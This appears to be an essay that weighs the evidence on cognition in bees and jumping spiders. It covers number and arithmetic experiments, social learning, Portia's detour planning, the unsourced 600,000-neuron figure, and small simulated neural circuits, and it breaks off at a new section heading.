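In 2018 Scarlett Howard and colleagues reported that bees treat zero as a number smaller than one. They showed bees cards with two different numbers of black shapes, from one to four, and rewarded them for choosing the smaller number. Once a bee was right more than 80% of the time, they gave it a choice between a blank card and a card with a single shape. Bees preferred the blank card. The bees also found it easier to tell zero from six than zero from one, just as vertebrates find it easier to compare numbers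 that are further apart.

A simpler explanation is that the bees were responding to visual features that tend to increase with number, rather than to number itself. Howard's team kept the total black area the same on every card, but cards with more shapes still tended to have a longer total outline, more frequent changes between light and dark (a higher spatial frequency), and shapes spread over a larger area. A blank card has no outline and no changes between light and dark, so a bee that had learned to choose less of either would prefer it without any idea of zero.

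MaBouDi and colleagues tested this by training 20 honeybees on the same set of cards, ten to choose more shapes and ten to choose fewer. The bees took 41 choices on average to get eight out of ten right, and when the researchers switched to a new shape, they followed the rule 71% of the time. This matched the original result. The researchers then offered four cards with two shapes each, two of which had more outline, a wider spread and a higher spatial frequency than the others. A bee that was counting should have had no preference, but about two thirds of the choices followed the visual cues. In the last test, the cards with two shapes had more of all three cues than the cards with three shapes, and the bees chose the wrong number 63% of the time.

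The team also simulated a network of nine neurons that responded only to spatial frequency, and it reproduced the main results of the 2018 experiment, including the preference for the blank card.

Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues, including Howard and Giurfa, replied in *Stimuli that fit* (2026) that the critics had miscalculated spatial frequency for bees by leaving out the low frequencies, which are fundamental to how bees see. After restoring these, Zanon and colleagues concluded that spatial frequency did not explain the bees' choices. In Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test*, Zanon says that what remains is "actual sensitivity to number".

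This reply works better against the simulated network than against the 20 bees. The network used only spatial frequency, so it is a poor model of a bee if bees do not see the cards that way. But outline length also rose with the number of shapes. A new calculation also does not explain why real bees preferred two shapes to three when the other cues pointed to two. On these cards, bees probably used number only when it agreed with a cue that was easier to see, if they used it at all.

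Other experiments are less vulnerable to this criticism. In *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, MaBouDi's group studied how bumblebees inspect the items on a card. They tested the bees with ten cards at once, designed to expose any reliance on outline, area, spread or spatial frequency, and found none. But they note that a bee could go by how long it takes to scan a card, which would not require a true sense of number. Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy*, suggest that the scanning itself makes the task easy. Irrelevant visual features affect people too, and explained half of the variation in adults' performance on a number task in one experiment that MaBouDi and colleagues cite.

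The most famous number experiment tested arithmetic. Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction*, trained 14 honeybees in a Y-maze. At the entrance, each bee saw a sample card with up to five shapes, all blue or all yellow. If the shapes were blue, the bee had to choose the card with one more shape, and if they were yellow, the card with one fewer. After two blue shapes, for example, the card with three earned sugar and the other card earned quinine. Each bee made 100 choices, which took four to seven hours, according to *Can bees do maths?* in The Conversation. By the end, the bees were right about 80% of the time.

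The researchers then tested the bees without rewards, using a new shape and a sample of three, which the bees had never seen as a sample. There were two tests of addition and two of subtraction, and chance was 50% in each:

| Sample | Correct card | Wrong card | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blue | 4 | 5 | 72% |
| 3 blue | 4 | 2 | 66% |
| 3 yellow | 2 | 1 | 64% |
| 3 yellow | 2 | 4 | 68% |

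Clint Perry, an expert on invertebrate intelligence who was not involved in the study, told Gizmodo that the bees could more easily have learned to choose whatever was similar to the sample. Howard and colleagues answer this kind of objection in a companion paper, *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* (2019). In training, the wrong card sometimes had the same number of shapes as the sample, so a bee that chose the most similar card would then have got quinine. The wrong card also sometimes had the larger number after blue or the smaller number after yellow, so a bee that chose by that rule would have made mistakes too.

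Neither shortcut alone fits the test results, but a mixture comes close. Choosing the number nearest the sample is always right in the first and third tests and no better than chance in the other two. Choosing the larger number after blue and the smaller after yellow is always right in the second and fourth tests but always wrong in the first and third. A bee that used the first shortcut for 70% of its choices and the second for the rest would score 70%, 65%, 70% and 65%, not far from the real scores. However, it would have to apply both without error, even though the training punished each of them some of the time. The four tests don't rule out this mixture, but it isn't a better explanation than arithmetic.

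Two other critics, Shaki and Fischer, wanted harder tests. According to *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, a review of methods, they argued that Howard's team should have compared problems with the same answer, such as 4 − 1 and 2 + 1. They did not yet consider the evidence for arithmetic and abstract concepts in bees conclusive. Howard and colleagues replied that they had used thousands of different patterns and controlled for several visual cues.

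Even if the bees judged amounts by eye instead of counting, they learned that one color meant slightly more and another meant slightly less, and they applied this to unfamiliar shapes. That is impressive learning, but it is much less than human arithmetic. Howard and colleagues do not claim that bees can add larger numbers.

### Learning from other bees

In the maze experiments, a human trainer decides what the bee will learn. Bees can also learn from each other, but researchers disagree about how much of a skill passes from one bee to another. Nityananda (2024), in *Social learning and culture in bees*, thinks simple associations account for most of this social learning.

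One experiment in his review shows how this could work. Researchers taught some bumblebees that another bee's presence meant sugar, and taught others that it meant quinine. All of them then watched bees visiting flowers of a particular color. The first group later favored that color and the second avoided it. Bees with no experience of foraging alongside others did neither. The observers were only linking the color to the other bees, and the other bees to sugar or quinine, though they may seem to be taking advice. In some other experiments, though, inexperienced bees approached flowers with bees on them, so there may also be an inborn attraction.

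Attraction to a place could explain part of how bumblebees learn to pull strings. In one experiment, a bee had to pull a string to drag an artificial flower out from under a low transparent table before it could drink. Lars Chittka, whose laboratory ran the experiment, writes in Natural History (2022) that only two of more than 100 bees solved the problem unaided. Both were unusually exploratory and kept reaching under the table until their feet happened to catch the string. Most of the others needed step-by-step training or had to watch a bee that already knew how. The skill then spread through a colony as other bees watched each new learner. But when the researchers moved the string, observers were no longer drawn to it, which suggests that they had learned its original location more than how to pull it.

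In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues taught bumblebees a task further from normal foraging, which was to move a ball to get a reward. Other bees learned the task by watching them. As a control, the researchers moved the ball with a magnet with no other bee present, and bees that saw this did not learn as well. Nityananda reads this as evidence that bees attend more to other bees, and then learn about the ball in the ordinary way.

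That explains why a demonstrator helps, but not everything the observers did. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) note in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* that the observers even improved on their demonstrator's behavior, which copying alone would not produce. Some bees also learned to roll balls without a demonstrator, so a bee could learn the task alone.

*Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) describes a puzzle box that bees could open by pushing a red tab one way or a blue tab the other. Bees in colonies with a trained demonstrator mostly adopted its method and stuck with it even after discovering the alternative. In two colonies without a demonstrator, 13 bees still worked out how to open the box, though they were less proficient at it.

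For their 2024 experiment, Bridges and colleagues redesigned the box so that bees could not open it alone. A bee now had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one, and only the second push revealed the sugar. Three colonies without a demonstrator had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and the third for 24. No bee opened a box. One pushed a blue tab all the way but did not go on to push the red one, and the bees gradually lost interest.

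The researchers then paired 15 untrained observers with trained demonstrators for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes each. Five observers learned to open the box on their own, and two of them opened ten or more boxes. None had received a reward for pushing the blue tab. Bridges and colleagues conclude that a bee can learn from another bee a behavior it could not discover for itself, an ability that many researchers considered uniquely human.

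Training the demonstrators took about two days each, compared with several hours for the simpler box. Bees would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put sugar under it, and they often gave up when the researchers removed it. Even trained demonstrators often tried the blocked red tab first. Nityananda is therefore not surprised that untrained bees failed, since earlier work had shown that bees need step-by-step training to learn two-stage tasks. He also denies that the experiment shows cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on the last, because humans invented the technique and the observers did not improve it.

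The way the successful bees opened the box also supports a simple explanation. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs separately, while others squeezed between them in one continuous movement. All five successful observers had watched a squeezer, and none of the five observers with the other kind of demonstrator succeeded. If technique made no difference, a split this uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive at best. But squeezing brings the first push much closer to the reward, which should make it easier for a bee to associate the two. Bridges and colleagues also point out that an observer following close behind would make much the same movements without having to imitate anything.

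Nityananda doubts that following mattered, because successful and unsuccessful observers did not differ significantly in how much they did it. But 15 pairs may be too few to detect a difference. Successful observers spent about twice as long following per session, and the result only just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). The experiment shows that a bee can learn a sequence with an unrewarded first step, given enough time with a bee that already performs it, but it does not establish what the observers learned from their demonstrators.

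### Slow learners and fast ones

Nityananda argues more broadly that researchers should pay less attention to whether bees can do humanlike things and more to how they do them, because simple mechanisms can solve difficult problems. If bees and a larger animal pass the same test by different methods, that is only weak evidence that both would pass another.

Bees have clear limits even on the tasks they can learn. They remember the sample in the matching test for only about five seconds. In another experiment that Giurfa's review covers, they learned to match a symbol to a number of items but could not match the number to the symbol. A child who knows that "3" means three things can usually do both. Bees trained to choose three items over two still chose three when offered three or four. They had learned a particular number, whereas many vertebrates would have learned to choose the larger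 one.

Bees' scores also tend to be modest. The arithmetic bees were wrong about a third of the time on the final tests. *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris* reports a newer experiment in which bumblebees learned to tell short flashes of light from long ones, a skill they would not need in nature. They did better than chance, but the statistical estimates correspond to only about 62% correct in one version of the experiment and 58% in the other.

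Whether bees learn slowly is harder to judge. Güntürkün and colleagues proposed that neuron number is a better predictor of how fast an animal learns and how well it generalizes than of what it can eventually master. Bees do not fit this neatly, since they learned a matching rule in 60 trials and transferred it to new stimuli. But trial counts from different procedures are not comparable, and bee researchers often select their most reliable foragers. Bridges and colleagues chose only highly motivated bees as observers, and two thirds of those still failed.

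Bees also differ in how well they learn. Chittka reports that average learning speed on a color task varied almost fivefold among 12 bumblebee colonies, and that the slowest colonies collected 40% less nectar in the field. Bees that learned colors quickly also tended to be good with shapes and smells, and quick to adapt when the rewards changed. So bees may have something like a general learning ability, at least for simple discriminations.

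Some of these differences seem to depend on how neurons connect. The mushroom bodies contain clusters of synapses called microglomeruli, and Chittka's team found that bees with a higher density of them learned faster and remembered for longer. Learning also increased the density, particularly when a bee had to remember several rewarding colors, so it is difficult to separate cause from effect. Still, the findings suggest that connections can make bees of the same species differ in ability, whether or not they have the same number of neurons.

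## What jumping spiders can do, and how sure the evidence is

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can choose a roundabout path to their prey on the first attempt, without any training, whereas the bees in the matching experiments had 60 trials to learn their rule. The spiders' brains would also fit on a pinhead. Writers who doubt that intelligence requires a large brain therefore like to cite *Portia*, often claiming that it has about 600,000 neurons. The behavior is fairly well documented, though mostly by one research group, but the neuron count is poorly documented.

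A jumping spider has eight eyes. Six of them detect movement across almost the whole surroundings, but without color or much detail. The two large front eyes see color and fine detail, but their field of view is less than five degrees wide (Mannino, Regolin and colleagues, 2023, *Study Replication*), or about three fingers at arm's length. Wertheim (2007), in *Web Media*, puts their resolution at 0.04 degrees, which is about as fine as a cat's and six times coarser than a human's. Each of these eyes is a long tube with no more than 1,500 light receptors at the back. Muscles swing the tubes back and forth, so the spider sees a scene a few pixels at a time and has to put the pieces together.

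Most of the roughly 6,000 jumping spider species probably eat mainly insects. *Portia* prefers other spiders, including some that could eat it, and often invades their webs to catch them. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, suggest that such dangerous prey favored flexible hunting. This flexibility has made *Portia* the main subject of research on how spiders think.

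### Routes to prey that is out of sight

In 1987 Robert Jackson and Stim Wilcox released a *Portia* on a tree trunk below another spider's web in a Queensland rain forest. According to Cross in *Comparative Cognition* (2024), the *Portia* turned one way and then another and wandered off, and the two men thought they had lost it. Later they saw it on a vine above the web. It lowered itself on a thread until it was level with the other spider, swung in and killed it.

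This *Portia* might have reached the vine by chance and only then noticed its prey. Fiona Cross and Jackson ruled out that kind of luck in the laboratory. They put a spider on a tower with a view of two boxes, one with lures made from dead spiders and the other with pieces of leaf. The tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. To reach a box, the spider had to climb down, cross the platform to one of two poles, and follow the walkway that began there. The correct route first led directly away from the prey. The researchers emptied both boxes once the spider had left the tower, so the spider could not check where the prey was.

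Cross and colleagues report that 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 the wrong one, a success rate of 94%. Each spider had only one trial and had never seen the apparatus before. Greshko (2016) reports in *Jumping Spiders Can Think Ahead, Plan Detours* that the experiment covered 14 species from *Portia*'s subfamily, all of which did well. Spiders that took the wrong walkway often paused on it, which Cross interprets as a sign that they had expected something else.

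The spiders must have remembered something they saw from the tower, but it may not have been much. A spider could follow the walkway with its eyes from the prey back to the pole, then remember only which pole to climb. It would still be deciding in advance, but it wouldn't need a mental map. A harder test would be to rearrange the walkways after the spider had climbed down. A spider that remembered where the prey was might find the new route, while one that remembered only the pole would climb the original pole, which no longer led to the prey.

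The result also doesn't show that *Portia* outperforms dogs and cats, which often do badly on barrier detour tests. Cross and colleagues point out that these tests mainly measure self-control. Their spiders did not have to resist going straight at the prey.

### Prey that changes while hidden

Psychologists test infants' memory by hiding a scene, altering it, and checking whether the infant looks at it for longer than at an unaltered one. Cross and Jackson adapted the method for *Portia africana*, recording whether the spider attacked instead of how long it looked. Each spider faced a lure for 30 seconds before a shutter hid it for 90 seconds. When the shutter rose on prey of a different species or color, significantly fewer spiders leapt at it than when the prey was the same. Turning the same prey to a new angle had no detectable effect.

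The spiders therefore remembered something about the prey other than a simple snapshot, which would no longer have matched after the prey had turned. A short list of features, such as a color and the look of a leg, would be enough. Mannino and colleagues cite work in which another jumping spider, a mosquito specialist, recognized stick figures of its prey even when their parts were scrambled.

In a later experiment, the spider looked at one or more prey from a tower, took a detour, and climbed a second tower with opaque walls before it saw the prey again, up to 21 minutes later. If the number had changed from one to two, three or four, or from two to three, four or six, the spider was less likely to complete the detour. Decreases, such as from two to one, had the same effect. Changes from three to four or from three to six had no significant effect. Cross and colleagues conclude that *Portia*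 represents one and two as distinct numbers and may treat three or more as "many".

In the bee experiments, larger numbers of shapes came with other visual cues. With the spiders, however, changing the size or arrangement of the prey without changing their number had no detectable effect. The spiders also don't seem to respond simply to the amount of prey. Going from one to two and going from three to six both double the amount, but only the change from one to two deterred them. Cross notes that human infants have a similar limit and argues that a tiny brain may restrict an animal less than people assume, but a shared limit on one task is weak evidence about other tasks.

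### Trial and error

*Portia* can pluck another spider's web with any of its eight legs or two palps (the small limbs beside its mouth), and it can move each one independently. Some of these signals resemble the struggles of a trapped insect. If a signal brings the web's owner closer, *Portia* repeats it. Otherwise, it tries others. Jackson's group and Wilcox studied these signals with a computer system that recorded them and played them back on webs. According to the magazine NZSM, *Portia* uses this method to catch nearly every kind of web-building spider from a tenth of its own size to twice its size.

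To test whether the spiders also use trial and error outside webs, Jackson's group put them on a small island in a tray of water. A spider could leave by swimming or by leaping, and the researchers had decided at random which would succeed. They used a plastic scoop to make waves that carried the spider to a surrounding ring of dry ground if it chose correctly and pushed it back to the island if it didn't. Most spiders repeated a method that had worked and switched if it had failed. In a later study of nine species, the seven that use trial and error on webs also solved this problem. The other two, which are not known to lure prey with signals, showed no sign of being able to solve it.

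The rule these spiders needed is very simple, and MaBouDi and colleagues' bees used the same shortcut when they were supposed to be comparing sizes. Still, the test shows that spiders can use the rule in a situation they would rarely meet in nature. A comparison within one species is more relevant to neuron number. *Portia* from a Philippine rain forest with many kinds of prey relied on trial and error more than *Portia* from a pine forest with fewer kinds, both on webs and on the island. The two populations presumably have similar numbers of neurons, so something else probably explains the difference.

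### How much of the work happens in the brain

Cross and Jackson infer that *Portia* uses internal representations, which are brain states that stand in for things the spider can't currently see. Cross and colleagues go further and argue that *Portia* fits the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of an animal that tries out solutions internally before it moves.

Other researchers attribute less of the spiders' ability to their brains. Cross's commentary responds to Louise Barrett, who favors embodied cognition, and to Hilton Japyassú and Kevin Laland, who favor extended cognition. In embodied cognition, an animal's body and movements do part of the problem-solving. In extended cognition, things outside the body also do part of it, and the most obvious candidate for a spider is silk. Either could help make up for a small brain.

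The web signals fit this view well. *Portia* doesn't need a model of its victim's mind, because the victim's movements show whether a signal is working. On the island, the waves similarly show whether the spider's attempt to escape is working. Even the detour test may depend partly on the body, since a spider that looks along the walkway from the prey to the pole ends up looking at where it has to go.

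The tests with hidden prey separate the two readings better. While the shutter is down, nothing around the spider shows what was behind it, but the spider still reacts if the prey has changed. Cross's reply relies on these experiments and on evidence that *Portia* adopts a "search image" of a kind of prey, which helps it find a hidden spider. Cross argues that the spider must use its brain for such tasks and that silk can't explain them.

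This is a good reply to the view that the web serves as the spider's memory. It is less effective against the milder view that *Portia* has internal memories but can keep them small because it relies so heavily on its eyes, movements and surroundings. A spider could pass most of these tests by remembering either a few features of its prey and the position of a pole, or a detailed picture of the scene. The experiments so far do not distinguish between these possibilities.

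*Portia*'s slowness fits the milder view. In number tests, primates usually respond within a few seconds, whereas *Portia* normally took a minute or longer and inspected the scene methodically first. Looking at one piece at a time, as bumblebees also do, may let the spider reuse the same neurons for work that a larger brain does all at once. If so, the spider needs fewer neurons but more time, and scores from tests without a time limit won't reflect the extra time.

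### Recognizing another spider

The regal jumping spider, *Phidippus regius*, lives alone and probably seldom meets the same spider twice, but Dahl and Cheng (2025) report in *Individual recognition in a jumping spider (Phidippus regius)* that it can recognize individuals. They let two spiders see each other through the transparent walls of their boxes for seven minutes, blocked the view for three, and then showed each spider either the same partner or a different one. They tracked the distance between the spiders with a camera and treated it as a measure of interest.

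In the first experiment, with 20 spiders, pairs stayed further apart when they met again and came closer when the partner was different. Dahl and Cheng repeated the series of meetings twice, at intervals of an hour. The difference shrank in the second session and had largely disappeared by the third, perhaps because the spiders now knew all their partners or were tired. So a second experiment, with 16 more spiders, ended by introducing a spider that the others had not met. They approached again, more strongly than they had for any change of partner in that session, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

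eLife published *Individual recognition in a jumping spider (Phidippus regius)* alongside its peer reviews, which were mixed. The editors rated the evidence that the spiders can tell familiar from unfamiliar individuals "solid", but the evidence for individual recognition and long-term memory "incomplete". One reviewer noted that the spiders had already met all their partners by the second session, yet they still reacted to a change of partner as if they had forgotten. The separations lasted only about an hour, whereas long-term memory generally means more than a day.

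This reviewer preferred a design used with ants and wasps. An animal meets B, then C, then B again, and finally D. If it treats B as familiar the second time but C and D as strangers, it remembers B in particular. Dahl and Cheng replied that their design is well established in infant research, and that the shrinking response showed memories building up. They revised the paper without adding experiments, and the reviewer's criticisms did not change. Another reviewer was satisfied with the revision and expected the study to be an important milestone.

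The doubts about recognition seem justified. The reaction to the stranger suggests that the spiders retained something about those they had seen before, but a spider could recognize a partner as familiar without knowing which one it was. The spiders in each final pair were also strangers to each other, so the distance between them depends on both spiders' reactions. *Familiar faces*, eLife's summary for general readers, makes a stronger claim than the reviews, saying that the spiders retain information about "who they have seen".

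### Few laboratories, few repeats

Most of the *Portia* experiments come from Jackson, Cross and their collaborators, who also wrote the main reviews. They have found similar results in several species and with different apparatus, so a fluke is unlikely. But a group can repeat its own mistakes, and the number experiment especially would be more convincing if another laboratory had replicated it.

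In an earlier study, 18 *Phidippus* spiders seemed to learn whether a circle or a cross marked a drop of sugar water, though they failed a harder test with partly hidden shapes. The experimenters had judged the spiders' choices by eye from videos. Mannino and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original study, repeated it with 30 spiders and used software to detect when a spider touched a drop. When the drops contained sugar or acid, the spiders that made a choice were right 79% of the time. When the drops contained neither, and so could not reveal the answer, the figure was 66%, which was not significantly better than chance. The spiders touched a drop in fewer than one in ten of these trials, which left few choices to analyze, so it remains unclear whether they had learned the shapes.

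### Where the 600,000 neurons come from

The figure of 600,000 neurons appears in Wertheim's 2007 magazine article, which gives no source and calls it roughly half the number in a fly or a honeybee. That can't be right for flies, since Pfeffer and Wolf put the housefly at 340,000. In a blog post based on a 2006 New Scientist article, *Iterating Towards Bethlehem*, the novelist Peter Watts gave *Portia*'s brain "less than a million neurons". He warned that the story was popular science and that no later reports had turned up in the research literature. *Bees are clever!* (BillK, 2015) quotes a mailing-list message in which Anders Sandberg gives *Portia* 600,000 neurons, "60% of a bee", and links to Watts's post.

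None of this leads back to a count, and there may never have been one. Cross and colleagues write that nobody has counted the neurons in a jumping spider's brain. The figures for other spiders are much lower. Propistsova, Makarova and colleagues (2023), in *Miniaturization does not change conserved spider anatomy*, found about 34,700 neurons in the central nervous system of *Rayforstia*, a spider less than a millimeter long, including 19,800 in the brain. For the large wandering spider *Cupiennius salei*, they cite about 100,000, including 50,890 in the brain. The rest are in the mass of nerve tissue below the brain, which serves the legs and abdomen.

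Measurements of an orb-weaving spider, *Leucauge mariana*, give a rough check on neuron counts. *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains* reports that in an adult, the layer containing the neurons' cell bodies has a volume of 88.3 million cubic microns, and the average cell body is 10.72 microns across. If the cell bodies are spheres, each takes up about 645 cubic microns, so the layer could hold at most about 137,000 of them, even with no gaps. The same calculation for a newly emerged spiderling gives about 123,000, although its brain has only 4% of the adult's volume.

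Young spiders can adjust their webs as flexibly as adults. If the spiderling figure is right, and they have nearly as many neurons as adults, only smaller ones, this shows that brain volume matters little but is almost no evidence about the effect of neuron number. There is also some evidence that being small is a handicap. Propistsova and colleagues cite a study in which small spiders searching for lost prey forgot where they had left it sooner than large spiders did.

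*Portia* could have more neurons than these spiders because it depends so heavily on vision. But 600,000 would be six times the total for *Cupiennius*, a much larger animal, and it would take a real count to make that believable. Any claim about how much *Portia* does with each neuron depends on which figure is right:

| Assumed neurons in *Portia* | Basis | Compared with a honeybee (810,000) | Compared with a fruit fly (139,255) | Human neurons for each *Portia* neuron |
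|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,890 | Brain of *Cupiennius* | 6% | 37% | 1.7 million |
| 100,000 | Whole central nervous system of *Cupiennius* | 12% | 72% | 860,000 |
| 600,000 | No known count | 74% | 431% | 143,000 |

If *Portia* has 600,000 neurons, the popular figure, it is roughly comparable to a bee, and its hunting adds little to the evidence from bees. If it has 50,000 to 100,000, it plans detours with fewer neurons than a fruit fly has, which is much stronger evidence that the arrangement of neurons matters more than their number. Its ability per neuron, by any measure, would then be six to twelve times higher than the popular figure implies. The comparison with mammals depends less on which count is right, because even 600,000 is less than a hundredth of the neurons in a mouse.

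## How few neurons these tasks need

Nobody knows how many neurons a jumping spider has, but researchers can estimate how few a task needs. They simulate a network of neurons, give it a task that an animal has passed, and test how small the network can be. About 5,000 simulated neurons were enough for one of the bee experiments, and four were enough for another. These models are a good reason to think that clever-looking behavior can require few neurons, though each relies on its designers to do part of the task.

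### How the mushroom bodies separate similar smells

Many models of insect learning start from the mushroom bodies, which have a fairly simple layout. *Analysis of fast calcium dynamics of honey bee olfactory coding* (Paoli, Wystrach and colleagues, 2024) describes this layout in honeybees. On each side of the brain, about 800 neurons carry information about smells to about 185,000 small neurons in the mushroom body, called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell takes input from only seven to ten of the 800, apparently at random, so each input neuron has to reach nearly 2,000 Kenyon cells. Other neurons inhibit the whole layer, so fewer than 20% of Kenyon cells respond to a smell and only about 5% are specific to it. The Kenyon cells converge on output neurons, which influence what the bee does.

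Learning changes the connections from the Kenyon cells to the output neurons. When a smell coincides with sugar, the synapses of the active Kenyon cells weaken. The next time the bee meets that smell, an output neuron fires less, and the drop prompts the bee to stick out its tongue.

A small example shows how the extra layer helps separate similar smells. Suppose two similar smells each activate five of ten input neurons, and four of those five are the same for both. The extra layer has 120 Kenyon cells, one for every possible set of three inputs, and each cell fires only if all three of its inputs are active. Each smell then activates ten Kenyon cells, only four of which respond to both smells, so the overlap falls from 80% to 40%.

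Suppose the animal then learns to associate A with sugar, and this learning switches off the output synapse of every cell that A activates. If the output neuron received the inputs directly, it would lose four fifths of its response to B as well, and the animal would treat the two smells almost alike. With the Kenyon cells in between, the output neuron keeps more than half of its response to B.

| | Inputs read directly | Kenyon cells that need three active inputs | Kenyon cells that need one active input |
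|---|---|---|---|
| Cells active for each smell | 5 of 10 | 10 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Cells active for both smells | 4 | 4 | 104 |
| Response to B left after learning A | 20% | 60% | 5% |

The last column shows why inhibition matters. If one active input were enough to make a Kenyon cell fire, nearly every cell would respond to both smells, and the extra layer would make the smells harder to tell apart. The expansion also helps with negative patterning. Some Kenyon cells fire only when inputs from both smells are active, so learning can treat the mixture separately from either smell alone.

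Paoli and colleagues tested the principle with recordings from real bees. They measured how the input neurons responded to smells, combined those responses into 100 artificial smells, and fed them to 1,000 simulated Kenyon cells, of which only the most active 10% could fire. The average correlation between smells fell from 0.71 in the inputs to 0.52 in the Kenyon cells, a smaller improvement than in the toy example. The model also correctly predicted that bees would learn well if the sugar came one or four seconds after the smell began, and poorly if the sugar came first, but it was wrong about how quickly bees respond after learning with a gap between the smell and the sugar.

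### Sameness and difference

The circuit above cannot by itself explain how bees in the 2001 matching experiment applied their rule to new stimuli, because it stores what it learns about blue and yellow in the synapses of the Kenyon cells for those colors. In *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018) overcame this limitation with a network of 144 input neurons, 5,000 Kenyon cells, eight output neurons and six inhibitory neurons.

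Their solution relies on a known property of Kenyon cells, which respond up to 50% less strongly to something the bee has just encountered. After the bee passes a blue sample, the blue arm therefore produces less total activity than the yellow one. The six inhibitory neurons add up the activity of the Kenyon cells and fire only if the total is high, which means that the stimulus is new. They inhibit the output neurons that make the bee enter an arm. Each time the bee enters an arm with these neurons active, their inhibitory synapses change by

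change in strength = −0.03 × (reward − ⅔)

where the reward is 1 for sugar and 0 otherwise. Sugar weakens the inhibition by 0.01, and its absence strengthens it by 0.02. When the rule is to match, a bee that chooses the new stimulus gets no sugar, so the inhibition grows until the bee tends to avoid anything new. When the rule is to choose the odd one, the inhibition shrinks and the bee comes to prefer new things. Because the six neurons register only how much activity there is, the habit carries over from colors to stripes or smells.

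Cope and colleagues ran 360 simulated bees, each with different random wiring, through 60 trials. The simulated bees learned at about the same pace as real bees, which averaged around 75% correct on the final tests, and they transferred the rule to new stimuli. When the researchers prevented the six neurons' synapses from changing, the transfer disappeared. With the same settings, the network could also learn single smells, reversals of a rule, and negative patterning.

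The researchers set two crucial numbers by hand. They multiplied the response to a repeated stimulus by 0.7, to imitate recordings from real bees, and adjusted the threshold of the inhibitory neurons so that only new stimuli would exceed it. The network also didn't have to process images, because each stimulus activated its own group of eight input neurons, with no overlap between groups and almost the same strength in each. In a real maze, a repeated but vivid stimulus might produce more activity than a new but faint one, and the mechanism would presumably fail. The timing also fits poorly, since the weaker response lasts for several minutes in real Kenyon cells, but bees remember the sample for only about five seconds.

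### Counting with four neurons, or one

Vasas and Chittka needed far fewer neurons to judge number because they gave the network the view of a bee flying over the shapes on a card one at a time. From one or two centimeters away, the model's 60-degree field of view covers a patch only about 1.2 to 2.3 centimeters wide, so the network receives input from one small part of the card at a time.

The first of the four neurons responds whenever the brightness changes. It feeds two memory neurons, each of which also excites itself, so its activity fades slowly. One memory neuron gets a strong signal and jumps almost to its maximum at any change. The other gets a weak signal and climbs a little with each change, which makes it a rough counter. The fourth neuron subtracts the counter's activity from the other memory neuron's, so its own activity falls as the bee passes more shapes. A bee looking for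 the smaller number should land if the fourth neuron's activity is still high at the end of the scan.

The circuit reproduced the main results of the 2018 experiment on zero, including the preference for a blank card. It also chose zero over two, which the real bees had failed to do. But the circuit didn't learn the task, because Vasas and Chittka set the strengths of its connections themselves. Nobody had recorded the bees' flight paths in that experiment, so they assumed an ideal path that crosses each shape exactly once. To fly such a path, a bee has to remember which shapes it has already visited, and the four neurons don't handle that memory. Vasas and Chittka acknowledge that nobody fully understands how bees do this, and they expect that a real brain would need tens of neurons to cope with noise.

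Scanning seems to save a lot of neurons. *Counting insects* describes an older model that takes in a whole display at once and needs 530 units to judge numbers up to about five. Even that is very few, since another 500 neurons would barely increase the total in a fruit fly's brain.

*Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* (Rapp, Nawrot and Stern, 2020) describes the model with the fewest neurons, a single simulated neuron trained to fire once for each shape a bee flew past. When the researchers used its counts to choose the card with more shapes, the choices were right roughly 60 to 70% of the time, about as often as those of real bees, though the scores varied widely. But this neuron has 10,000 input synapses, all adjusted by training, and a simulated visual system prepares its input. In a separate task, counting handwritten digits, the researchers compared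 it with a conventional artificial network that had 11,079 parameters, which makes the two almost the same size if each synapse counts as a parameter. A neuron count can therefore make a model look far smaller than it is, because most of what the model learns is in its synapses.

### Recognizing patterns by moving

The third model does more of the visual processing itself. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (2025), from HaDi MaBouDi's group, simulates a bee that sweeps sideways past a pattern and takes five overlapping glimpses, each 75 by 75 pixels. The glimpses activate 5,625 light receptors, which feed successive layers of 625, 250 and 50 neurons. Built-in delays make the signals from all five glimpses reach the last layer together, so each of its 50 neurons responds to a sequence of views. These neurons send their signals on to Kenyon cells and a single output neuron.

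The model learns in two stages. In the first, it processes 50,000 short sequences from 100 photographs of flowers and natural scenes, without reward. Connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, while inhibition among the 50 neurons increases if they respond alike. The neurons come to detect edges moving in particular directions, much like neurons in real insects. In the second stage, reward weakens the synapses between active Kenyon cells and the output neuron, and punishment mostly strengthens them.

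The simulated bees' accuracy depended on how they moved. They learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign with at least 96% accuracy if they scanned only the lower half of the pattern, as real bees tend to do. If they scanned the whole pattern, their accuracy fell to 60 to 63%, which is worse than real bees. They scored 60% if they kept still and 70% if they moved too fast. The model also learned to recognize a photograph of a human face, and like real honeybees it failed when the faces were upside down. A version with 36 neurons in the last visual layer still passed these tests, while one with 16 could distinguish simpler patterns but not faces.

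The researchers supplied the model's flight path, including which part of the pattern to scan, whereas a real bee has to discover this for itself. The model also failed a task that real bees can solve, remembering how lines are oriented in each quarter of a pattern. The researchers suspect the task requires longer and more flexible scanning, and perhaps a working memory. Only 50 neurons carry the visual information to the mushroom body, but the model has about 6,500 cells before that point.

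### What a fly's wiring does by itself

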